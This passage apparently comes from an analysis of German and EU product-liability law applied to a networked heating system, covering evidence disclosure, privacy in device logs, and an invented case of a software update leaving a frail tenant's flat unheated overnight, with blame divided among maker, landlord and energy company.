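- the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence after her request;
- she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances.

If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. If the technology is so complicated that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove her case even with the maker's evidence, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The maker can rebut all these presumptions.

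A maker that never recorded the valve's position has nothing to disclose, and it is doubtful whether a court could treat the missing record as a failure to disclose. The Directive therefore gives makers some reason to keep few records. But a maker without records will find it harder to rebut a presumption based on an obvious malfunction or a likely defect. A clear legal duty to keep records would remove the doubt about how a court could treat missing ones.

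Article 9 also covers only the parties to the case, so a tenant who sues the maker may be unable to get the energy company's command log. Germany's new Product Liability Act, published on 27 October 2026, addresses this. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), courts will be able to order disclosure of evidence by third parties, including suppliers, software and service providers, and the authorities that monitor product safety. In *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion claims credit for including the authorities, whose files could show whether other homes had the same fault.

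The act applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It lets a court order a defendant to compile documents from information it already has, so a maker can't refuse just because its valve data are scattered across several databases. For trade secrets such as source code, the court can appoint an expert to examine them, while the other side has access only through its lawyers, at least at first.

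Third parties have more protection than defendants. They can refuse to hand over evidence on the same grounds as a witness, for example to protect a trade secret. German witnesses may also refuse to answer questions if the answer would directly cost them money, so a landlord who might himself be liable could try to withhold his alert log. A court can penalise a third party that refuses without good reason, but A&O Shearman explain that it can't presume a defect from the refusal. That makes sense, since the maker could otherwise have to pay because an energy company withheld evidence.

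The extension was controversial. Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports on a hearing in April at which the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that a national parliament had the power to introduce the extension. The Directive limits stricter national rules, so a third party may well raise the same doubt in court. Felix Methmann, of the federation of consumer organisations, wanted a right to evidence before suing. Wagner saw little need for this, because a company that expects a court to order disclosure has a reason to show its evidence early to deter a hopeless claim. His argument works best when the evidence favours the company. If the evidence is damaging to the company, a tenant may still have to pay for a lawsuit to find that out.

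The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) objected in their *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that firms would have to produce elaborate documentation to protect themselves against speculative demands for evidence. The upper house had proposed an explicit ban on such demands, but parliament did not add it. Some of that documentation is worth having anyway for a heating system that can hurt people, because engineers need the same records to find and fix a fault.

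### The privacy cost of detailed records

A heating log detailed enough to reconstruct an accident also reveals much about a tenant's private life. Lawyers for the heating system's maker might request months of entries to argue that she often left her windows open. AI agents' logs can reveal even more, because they may contain the emails and documents that the agents read.

The loss of privacy comes mostly from a few kinds of record. Commands from the energy company, software versions and network faults reveal little about a tenant, so the maker can keep them for years. Motion readings reveal much more. One reading a minute produces 1,440 entries a day, while a log of each change between "occupied" and "empty" might need only six. But an investigator with only those six entries could not check whether the sensor had missed somebody sitting still.

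The thermostat could keep the detailed readings inside the flat for two weeks and then overwrite them. A 48-hour limit would protect privacy better, but a tenant in hospital for a week could lose the evidence before she could ask for it. If the flat became dangerously cold, or a request for heat had no effect, the thermostat would preserve the readings from the hours before and after. The tenant or a relative acting for her could also preserve readings manually, since the worst failures may be ones the system does not detect. Nobody else should be able to open them without her consent or a court order.

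This arrangement still puts the privacy of tenants who never have an accident at risk, because anyone who breaks into the thermostat can read two weeks of data about their lives. The tenants should know this, and the maker should encrypt the readings. To limit the private information in an AI agent's log, the log can record which file the agent opened and changed, with a code that identifies the version, without copying the contents.

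### An invented accident on a freezing night

The following accident is invented. In 2027 a German landlord installs the heating system in his block of thirty flats. In January 2028 the maker tries out a new version of the thermostat software in three of the flats, two of them empty. A frail 83-year-old man lives in the third, and the landlord knows the man has just come out of hospital. It is −8 °C outside. With the valves shut, the difference between the flat's temperature and the outdoor temperature shrinks by 5 percent every hour.

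| Minute | Time | Event | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,080 | 2.00 | The maker installs the new version | 21 °C |
| 0 | 20.00 | The energy company sends a two-hour reduction, and the valves close | 21 °C |
| 120 | 22.00 | The reduction should end, but the new version leaves the valves shut | 18.2 °C |
| 130 | 22.10 | An alert reaches the landlord's phone, which is on silent | 17.9 °C |
| 160 | 22.40 | The tenant presses "More heat". The display changes to "Accepted", but the valves do not move | 17.3 °C |
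| 360 | 2.00 | The tenant is asleep | 13.3 °C |
| 660 | 7.00 | A nurse finds him confused and very cold, and calls an ambulance and the landlord, who turns on the heat | 8.5 °C |

"Accepted" meant only that the maker's server had received the request. The server placed it behind the energy company's command, which the new version still treated as in force. The tenant went back to bed to wait for the radiators to warm up.

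| Minute | Who could see what | Who could command heat | Who could update | Who could stop the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Energy company and tenant: a two-hour cut | Landlord, maker | Maker | Energy company, landlord, maker |
| 120 | Maker: valves still shut, if anyone checked its log | Landlord, maker | Maker | Energy company, landlord, maker |
| 130 | Landlord: a cold flat, if he read the alert | Landlord, maker | Maker | Energy company, landlord, maker |
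| 160 | Tenant: a cold room and the word "Accepted" | Landlord, maker | Maker | Energy company, landlord, maker |
| 660 | Nurse and landlord: a cold flat | Landlord, maker | Maker | Energy company, landlord, maker |

Three organisations could have restored the heat at any time during the night, but none did. The energy company's screen showed the cut as finished. The maker had nobody on duty after 18.00, although it was testing new software in an occupied flat. The tenant could close his radiator valves by hand but could not open them.

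Each organisation's log suggests that it was not at fault. The energy company's log records that the cut ended on time, the maker's records that its server accepted the tenant's request, and the landlord's portal lists the heating as on. Only the valve's record shows that it never opened. The thermostat uses universal time, which is an hour behind German winter time, so it records the tenant's request at 21.40 instead of 22.40. An investigator who overlooked this would conclude that he asked for heat during the agreed cut and that the system was right to make him wait.

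#### Who has to answer for it

The maker bears most of the blame. Its staff decided to try the software in an occupied flat in freezing weather, with nobody watching, and to display "Accepted" before anything had happened. Even if they didn't know about this fault, they knew that new software can have faults. The maker is also liable without proof of carelessness, because the defect was in software under its control. A court would probably presume the defect, since a heating system that accepts a request for heat and stays off for eight hours is obviously malfunctioning. It would also presume that the defect caused the tenant's hypothermia, because hypothermia is a typical result of such a failure.

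The landlord deserves blame for making himself the only person to receive alerts, with no deputy, when he knew a frail man lived there. Having his phone on silent for one evening matters much less. Under German tenancy law, he owes compensation for a defect that appears during the tenancy if he is responsible for it or fails to repair it in time. A court would therefore have to decide whether a careful landlord would have made sure somebody read the alerts during a severe frost. The answer is probably yes, given what he knew about the tenant.

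The energy company's command would have been harmless if the cut had ended on time. The company still deserves some blame, because it should have asked for confirmation that the heat was back on, particularly on such a cold night. Its legal position is stronger. The German government's bill for the new act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), gives the example of a navigation service that suddenly fails and causes a driverless car to crash. The service's provider can then be liable along with the car's maker. The energy company's service did not fail, so the tenant would probably need to prove negligence, for instance by showing that the company knew earlier cuts had not ended.

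The cloud supplier isn't to blame, because its servers worked all night and it had no reason to examine the messages that passed through them. The tenant isn't to blame either, because he used the only control he had and believed the display.

Suppose the harm comes to €80,000. The maker owes the tenant the whole amount, even if the landlord is also liable. Under the bill's rule for dividing the cost, which parliament left unchanged, the shares depend mainly on how far each party caused the damage. If a court put the landlord's share at a quarter, the maker could recover €20,000 from him.

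#### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the radiators had a switch that opened the valves by hand. If the tenant had used it at 22.40, the flat would have warmed up and he would not have needed to go to hospital. If he had left it alone, the allocation of blame would change very little, because the word "Accepted" gave him no reason to use it. But if the display had read "Request failed. Open the valve by hand", and he had understood this, could reach the valve and still left it shut, a court might reduce his compensation for his own fault. The maker would also deserve less blame, because it would have given him an accurate message and a control that worked.

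Suppose the landlord read the alert at 22.10 and went to bed. If he had turned on the heat, the flat would have fallen no lower than about 18 degrees. He is much more to blame in this case, because he knew about the danger and could have ended it with one command. The maker would still owe the tenant €80,000, but might recover half of it from the landlord instead of a quarter. His blame also depends on how the alert was worded. He could reasonably leave "Device notice: 1 new" until morning, but not "Flat 12 below 18 degrees, heating not responding", which describes an emergency.

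Finally, if the landlord had refused the new version, the old one would have ended the cut at 22.00 and nobody would have been hurt. But suppose the maker found the fault at noon and sent a correction, which the landlord refused. As with the blocked correction discussed earlier, the maker remains liable to the tenant, and the landlord's share depends on whether the notice warned him that valves might stay shut or mentioned only "minor improvements". The system should therefore keep the text of the notice as well as a record that the update was refused.
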